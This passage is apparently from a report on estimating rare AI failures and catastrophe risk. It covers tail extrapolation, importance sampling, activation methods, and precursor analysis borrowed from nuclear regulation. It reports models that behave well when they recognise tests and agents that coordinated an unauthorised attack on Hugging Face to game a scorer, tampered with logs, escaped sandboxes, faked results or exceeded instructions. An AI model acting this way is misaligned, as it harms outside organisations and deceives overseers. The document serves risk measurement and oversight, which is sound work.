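Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, an AI model with fixed instructions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on messages that real users had sent to a chatbot and a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to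 2,050, less than a tenfold increase, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They trace the error to several causes. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true tail curves away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of input that is missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low.

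In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains no attacks, the line fitted to its scores describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common inputs can do better.

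They propose training the model so that its highest scores do follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. With the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by less than half. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

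### Making failures common on purpose

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare event's probability by making the event more common in tests, then correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. A tester finds a way to draw failing inputs 10,000 times as often, runs 1,000 trials and sees ten failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 10 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. But the tester must know which inputs to favour. If the model also fails on a second kind of input that the altered sample almost never includes, the estimate will usually be too low.

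Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of failure without finding an input that causes it. An AI model passes each input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called *activations*. An analyst could describe the spread of activations in the first layer with a simple formula, calculate the spread this implies in the next layer, and continue to the output. In the paper's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. But if they always occur together, the probability is 1%.

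For the Center, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used very small language models with one, two and four layers, far fewer than leading models have. Each approach estimated the probability that a model would choose a particular *token*, a word or piece of a word, as its next output. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input and chose tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found those probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to turn up in ordinary sampling.

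Two versions of importance sampling performed best. The version that changed the probability of each input token separately did better on the smaller models, while the version that searched for combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones. The best method based on activations came third. It splits each set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part as if they were independent, which can turn 65,000 samples into over four billion artificial ones. A fourth method, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same answer every time.

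The ranking is uncertain because it depends on how the estimates are scored. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero because it found no failing input, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They developed a scoring rule that can handle zeros and a new activation method, and tested them on small models with one, two and four layers. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method usually did best. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method could score better because it tends to overestimate, which in effect gives it a safety margin, though not one whose size anyone chose.

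Wu and Hilton still see a reason to study activations. Some functions scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input to produce a chosen output. Importance sampling fails on these functions, but treating the scrambled results as random lets an analyst estimate the probability of any output.

### Rarer events and larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) moved from single tokens to whole answers. The researchers asked five openly available models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. They then adjusted the models' activations to make harmful answers more common and corrected for this by importance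 sampling, which let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate rare failure rates by comparing a model before and after safety training. They reverse the change training made to the model's word probabilities, and continue past the original model until the failure is common. They count failures there, measure how quickly the failure rate is changing, and extrapolate back to the trained model. In one example, the failure was writing code that leaks information about a password through its running time. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, and the method worked for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000 in versions of Qwen3-8B. The tester needs access to both models' word probabilities, which outsiders usually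 don't have for commercial systems.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies the rarest events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Its method alters a model's weights to make the event common. Yang and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion weights. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. They also tried the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) and report that it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

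*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can be used on commercial models because it requires only sending prompts and reading replies. The researchers looked for prompts that make a model write extremely long replies, which waste computing power. Suppose a tester keeps the tenth of the prompts with the longest replies, creates variations of those prompts that give replies at least as long, and again keeps the top tenth. After three rounds, she has reached replies with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues did this with as few as 200 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts were random strings of tokens, drawn from a distribution they built from another model's vocabulary. They say the results allow comparisons between models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs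 in ordinary use.

### How many orders of magnitude?

| Work | Models | How far it was checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Claude models of 2024 | 100 times as many queries as in the test | Within a factor of 10 in 86% of forecasts |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Eleven open models | Real prompts, about 8 times as many as in the test | Too low for all eleven |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Versions of Qwen3-8B | Rates down to about 1 in 100,000 | Within a factor of 3 in 37 of 41 estimates |
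| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Rates down to 1 in a billion | Within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeats |

The first two rows concern inputs that nobody has tried. The evidence supports extrapolating by about two orders of magnitude if future queries come from the same source as the test queries. At that distance, a safety multiplier of ten would have covered at least 86% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts. They checked extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but their results on real prompts show that even one order of magnitude can be too far when the source is varied.

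The last two rows concern known prompts, where the uncertainty is about what the model will output. Testers can measure much lower rates here, but they can measure rates as low as one in a billion only for small models and events that the researchers defined in advance. A failure rate of one in a billion answers to one prompt is also little evidence about the rate for the next prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

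Within these limits, extrapolation has an advantage over the catastrophe models in earlier sections because researchers can hold back some of the data, measure how wrong the forecasts are, and choose a safety multiplier based on that error.

### When real use differs from the test

That multiplier is valid only while the inputs keep coming from the same source. Suppose one request in ten million triggers a failure. If someone publishes that request online and it grows to one request in 10,000, the failure rate rises a thousandfold, although the model has not changed. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two sources of inputs are almost identical by measures such as relative entropy, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough.

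The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as in the research that Mehta cites. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will measure a rate of 1 in 100,000, and more tests of the same kind will only make this wrong figure more precise. If they find no failures in 3,000 tests, only about 30 of those tests are informative, and the upper limit on the real rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

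Testers could correct the measured rate by dividing it by the share of tests that the model fails to recognise as tests. But if they think this share is 1% and it is really 0.1%, the corrected rate is still ten times too low. Extrapolation and importance sampling don't avoid this problem, because both estimate what the model would do in the test situation. Extrapolation fits its line to the highest scores, which come from the same tests.

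The Alignment Research Center argues that low-probability estimation could eventually help. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests should occasionally mistake one for real use. An honest model would hardly ever cause a catastrophe by accident, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the rate over a range of inputs broad enough to give every possible real situation some probability. This is a reasonable research goal, but the Center acknowledges that its activation methods have not beaten importance sampling. It also doesn't know how to build the automatic catastrophe detector that the calculation needs.

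A new kind of failure poses a different problem, because there may be no smaller version of it to measure. The probability of an offensive word can rise gradually from one prompt to the next, which gives the analyst a trend to extrapolate. But suppose an AI agent can cause a disaster only if it has access to a payment system, finds an unknown flaw in it and has a reason to exploit it. Its risk score may stay at zero in every test that lacks one of these conditions. All of these methods also require someone to define the failure first, so they can't estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has thought of.

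Finally, a harmful output doesn't always lead to harm in the world. Suppose people send a model ten billion requests a year, and one answer in ten million contains real help with an attack. That makes 1,000 such answers a year. If one in 1,000 of them leads to a catastrophe, we should expect one catastrophe a year, but if only one in ten million does, we should expect one every 10,000 years. Sampling more answers doesn't narrow this range, although trials like Hong and colleagues' can help. Less separates output from harm with AI agents, whose output may itself be the harmful act, such as deleting a company's database. Even then, the size of the loss depends on whether the company kept a backup, which a test of the model doesn't measure.

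## What can near misses show about a catastrophe that has not happened?

In 2026, some AI models broke into the computers of real organisations while being tested. No public report puts the harm above California's thresholds for a catastrophe, but the models completed some of the steps that lead to one. Safety engineers call an event like this a *precursor*, or near miss. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so analysts can count them even when no catastrophe has happened.

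### How the nuclear regulator does it

The NRC has analysed precursors to reactor core damage since 1979. Outside scientists who reviewed the Reactor Safety Study had recommended this in 1978, and the Three Mile Island accident made it urgent. An analyst takes something that happened at a plant and calculates how likely it was to lead to core damage, given the safeguards that still worked. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two versions of the calculation.

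The first version is for an event that could start an accident, such as losing power from the grid. In February 1996 a transformer at the Catawba 2 reactor shorted out during a storm, and the plant lost outside power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker that should have connected one of them failed to close, and operators took almost two and a half hours to close it. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. With invented figures, a 5% chance of the other generator failing and a 4% chance of the operators then not restoring power in time would give the same result (0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002).

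The second version is for a fault that goes undiscovered while nothing else goes wrong. Suppose a reactor's yearly probability of core damage is 1 in 100,000 when a certain generator works and 3 in 100,000 when it doesn't. A test shows that the generator would not have worked at any time in the past 96 days. The fault added 2 in 100,000 × 96/365, or about 5 in a million, to the probability of core damage over that period.

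An event normally counts as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. American plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A first screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the other 24 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported in this way.

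To get from single events to a yearly risk, the analyst adds up all the kinds of precursor:

catastrophes per year = Σ (precursors of each kind per year × chance that one becomes a catastrophe)

The NRC does this by adding the probabilities for all the year's precursors and dividing by the number of reactor-years. Here is an invented year with 100 reactors:

| Precursor | Number | Chance of core damage, each | Contribution |
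|---|---|---|---|
| Generator out of order | 7 | 5 in a million | 35 in a million |
| Fire with partial loss of power | 1 | 400 in a million | 400 in a million |

The total is 435 in a million for 100 reactor-years, or one case of core damage in about 230,000 reactor-years. Without the fire, it would have been one in 2.9 million. In real totals, too, a few precursors account for much of the risk. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the decade's risk. Over the 20 years to 2018, the NRC attributes about 24% of the risk from 292 precursors to the damage found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. A few years without a bad precursor therefore prove little about the risk, just as a few years without a large loss prove little about an insurer.

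Analysts can count how often precursors happen, but they need a risk model to estimate the chance that one becomes a meltdown, and early results show that these estimates can be far off. Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the first analysis found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 and estimated core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. That is 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. Most rates based on later counts of real meltdowns also exceed the study's figure, but only by a factor of about 4 to 15. At 2.3 in 1,000, American reactors should have had eight or nine meltdowns by the end of 2011, but they had one. Safety improvements after Three Mile Island explain some of the difference (the estimate for 1980 and 1981 was already down to 1.6 in 10,000). The first analysts also used the same crude event trees for every plant of a given type.

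### The break-ins of 2026

The best-documented AI precursor is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes AI agents that coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored a hacking test. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board, although each ran in its own isolated environment.

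A risk model for loss of control has to estimate whether agents will leave a test environment and attack outsiders without being told to, and whether they will cooperate. This incident is direct evidence on both. The isolation between agents failed, and so did the isolation from the outside world. It is much harder to say that any barrier held at the last step, severe damage, because the investigators describe agents that were trying to get a better score, not to do damage, and a defence can't be said to have held if nobody attacked it. An NRC analyst can give an unused backup pump its usual failure rate, based on records of tests and real demands. There is no such rate for a company's defences against hundreds of cooperating agents with a destructive aim, or for how often agents would have such an aim, so both numbers remain guesses.

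Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests with a faulty set-up, Anadolu Agency reported. This was human error in containment, and it resembles the NRC's undiscovered generator fault. The tests went back to April, so an analyst should ask how long the fault existed and what a model could have done in that time, as well as what the models actually did. The barrier between the tests and the outside world failed. The harm stayed limited, but that may be due as much to the targets as to any safeguard. Nobody knows how likely a breach of an ordinary organisation is to spread into a disaster.

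Unlike the other two cases, the UK AI Security Institute's tests have a known number of attempts. The Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These results inform the estimate for an earlier step, in which an agent exceeds its instructions. That happened in 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Runs are a better unit to count than actions because the actions cluster; 19 independent actions would have occurred in about 18 different runs. The tests provide no evidence about the barriers around an agent in ordinary use, so the share of such actions that would get past them is also a guess.

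The size of these guesses matters more than the number of incidents. Suppose an analyst counts the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches as four break-ins in one year.

| Chance that a break-in becomes a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | One in 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 250 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | One in 25,000 years |

Four break-ins without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a break-in becoming one is below 53%. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If none was a catastrophe and each had the same chance of becoming one, that chance is below 6.6% at the same confidence level. But faking a result is hardly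 comparable to attacking a company, and the bound for the dangerous incidents alone is much weaker because there are fewer of them.

### Refuting a risk model early

Precursors are more useful for showing that a risk model is wrong. Suppose a model published in 2025 had predicted one break-in by AI agents every ten years.

| Break-ins in one year | Probability if the model is right |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 9.5% |
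| At least 2 | 0.5% |
| At least 3 | 1 in 6,500 |
| At least 4 | 1 in 260,000 |

Anthropic's three breaches may have had a common cause, so a cautious analyst would count them as one event. The total for 2026 would then be two events. If the model were right, that would happen only 0.5% of the time, so she could reject the model without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

She could also estimate the correction. Two events in one year are compatible with a true rate between 0.24 and 7.2 a year, so the predicted rate of 0.1 is too low by a factor of 2.4 to 72. If each break-in in the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the model's estimate of catastrophe risk was 1 in 10,000 a year, and the corrected estimate is between about 1 in 4,100 and 1 in 140. This safety margin is based on data, but it covers only the frequency of break-ins. The modeller could reply that the break-ins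 were milder than the ones in the model and that 1 in 1,000 is now too high. To prevent this, a developer or regulator should ask in advance for the predicted rate of break-ins, the chance that each becomes a catastrophe, and a definition of a break-in.

Testing a model's predictions of near misses is far more likely to expose an error than waiting for a catastrophe. If a model puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and it is really 1 in 100, only a catastrophe could expose the error, and the chance of one within ten years is about 10%. If the model predicts one break-in every ten years and the true rate is one a year, an analyst who rejects the model after seeing at least two break-ins in three years will catch the error 80% of the time. She will wrongly reject an accurate model less than 4% of the time.

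A precursor can also reveal that a risk model is missing a scenario, which is the kind of error other tests are worst at finding. To analyse an event, the NRC has to locate it in the plant's event trees. Sattison points out that if a noteworthy event doesn't fit anywhere in them, the risk model may be inadequate. SaferAI's nine cyber models cover misuse, so each starts with human attackers, such as amateurs, criminal gangs or states. The attack on Hugging Face fits none of these models because nobody ordered it. This near miss revealed a gap that applying a multiplier to the nine estimates would not have revealed.

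Near misses don't help people estimate the risk of a catastrophe if they are taken as reassurance. The eroded seals on early Shuttle flights were precursors to the Challenger accident, but NASA officials took the erosion as evidence of a safety factor of three.

### One attack or seven hundred?

Counting near misses requires a rule for which events qualify, and even the NRC's rule can look arbitrary. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant led to an automatic shutdown with a 6 in a million chance of core damage. That July, a loss of outside power at South Texas 1 carried a 4 in a million chance. The NRC classifies only the second as a precursor, because it raises the cut-off for such events at plants where a routine kind of breakdown already carries more risk, and Waterford's cut-off was 18 in a million. Different NRC programmes can also rate the same event differently. For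 a transformer failure at the Clinton plant in 2017, the precursor analysts calculated an 8 in a million chance of core damage, while inspectors who rated the operator's individual mistakes put each in the lowest category, below one in a million.

Changing the rule for what counts as a precursor can create a false trend. The NRC identified 63 precursors in 1987 and 32 in 1988, but it introduced the one-in-a-million cut-off between the two counts, and only 33 of the 63 met it. Sattison advises against inferring overall risk trends from the programme's reports for this reason. Many events also never received a probability estimate. In 1990, analysts evaluated 28 precursors but set aside 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information.

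There is no agreed rule yet for counting AI near misses. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one event or as one per agent. One or two agents seemed responsible at first, but the investigation raised the number to roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The dates are also a matter of choice. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the start of the period they covered. One event is the sensible count for estimating how often such attacks start, because the agents shared a message board and a goal. The number of agents matters for estimating how much damage an attack could do.

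### Reports that never arrive

AI companies also decide much of what the public learns. OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access, and Wijk and colleagues state that it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed. Other companies may have had break-ins that they did not notice or announce.

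Because some incidents go unreported, the known count can still be evidence that a model predicts too few precursors, but not that it predicts too many. If a model predicts one break-in in ten years and two become known in one year, any unreported cases would put the prediction further off. But if a model predicts 20 a year and only two become known, the model may still be right and the reporting poor. Selective reporting also makes comparisons over time unreliable, as it does for ordinary hacking losses.

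Break-in rates from tests are also hard to apply to ordinary use. They may be far too high, because testers tell agents to hack and often remove safeguards, or too low, if ordinary users give agents access that no tester would. A company that doubles its testing will probably have more incidents even if its models do not change. Still, Anthropic's models breached real organisations, so these incidents belong in an estimate of the total risk from developing AI, but they need adjusting before they are used in an estimate for the finished product.

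### Catastrophes without a warning

Suppose each event of a given type has a probability *q* of becoming a catastrophe. The average number of near misses before the first catastrophe is then (1 − *q*)/*q*. If *q* is 1 in 1,000, the average is 999. If *q* is one half, the average is one, and half the time there will be no near misses. Precursor analysis therefore works best where several barriers stand between the precursor and the disaster, and worst on the most dangerous routes, where an event is likely to become a catastrophe.

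A pathogen attack planned with help from AI might not be preceded by any visible near misses, because the attacker has every reason to hide the early steps. The first attempt that anyone notices could be the one that succeeds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not include security events in its precursor programme. Unlike a faulty diesel generator, an attacker may wait for the worst moment, so ordinary failure rates would underestimate how likely the remaining safeguards are to fail.

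Future AI agents could also become better at concealment. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack on Hugging Face was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That is one person's opinion, but if agents did learn to hide their actions, the number of known precursors would fall while the risk rose. A falling count therefore suggests lower risk only if the chance of detection has stayed the same.

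### What developers must report

The NRC's method depends on a law that requires nuclear plants to report every event that departs from the conditions of their licence or weakens a safety function, even if it causes no harm. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute" because the NRC has inspectors at every plant and the penalties are severe.

The AI reporting duties in force in late 2026 mostly apply only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, normally within 15 days. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially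 higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face could fall under the fourth kind, since Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs during a test of hacking, not of deception, but a lawyer could argue that it does not. A set-up error that exposes outsiders to an agent for three months without injuring anyone would probably not have to be reported.

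The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it too defines these mainly by the harm they cause. New York's RAISE Act also requires reporting of critical safety incidents, as Jackson and colleagues note, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

These laws will give regulators a more complete count of the worst incidents, but regulators will still lack the number of agent runs, which they need to turn a count into a rate. They will also receive few reports of safeguards that failed harmlessly, though such failures make up most of the NRC's precursors. Trout and colleagues have compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use as a first attempt at a rate, but they warn of biases in both figures. They also want to add compulsory disclosure of severe incidents in the United States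 and a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation. The database would be the better source of near misses, because staff could report a failed safeguard without exposing their employer.

The chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe would remain the least reliable estimate, but researchers could rerun an AI incident many times to study it, which is impossible with a damaged nuclear reactor. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved. Researchers could put the same agents into a sealed copy of the situation 1,000 times, remove one barrier at a time, and record how far they get. The agents might recognise the copy as a test, and the copy would not include everything in the real world. But if the agents reached the last barrier in 200 of the 1,000 runs, a risk model that had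 assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance for that step would need correcting, even though no catastrophe had happened.
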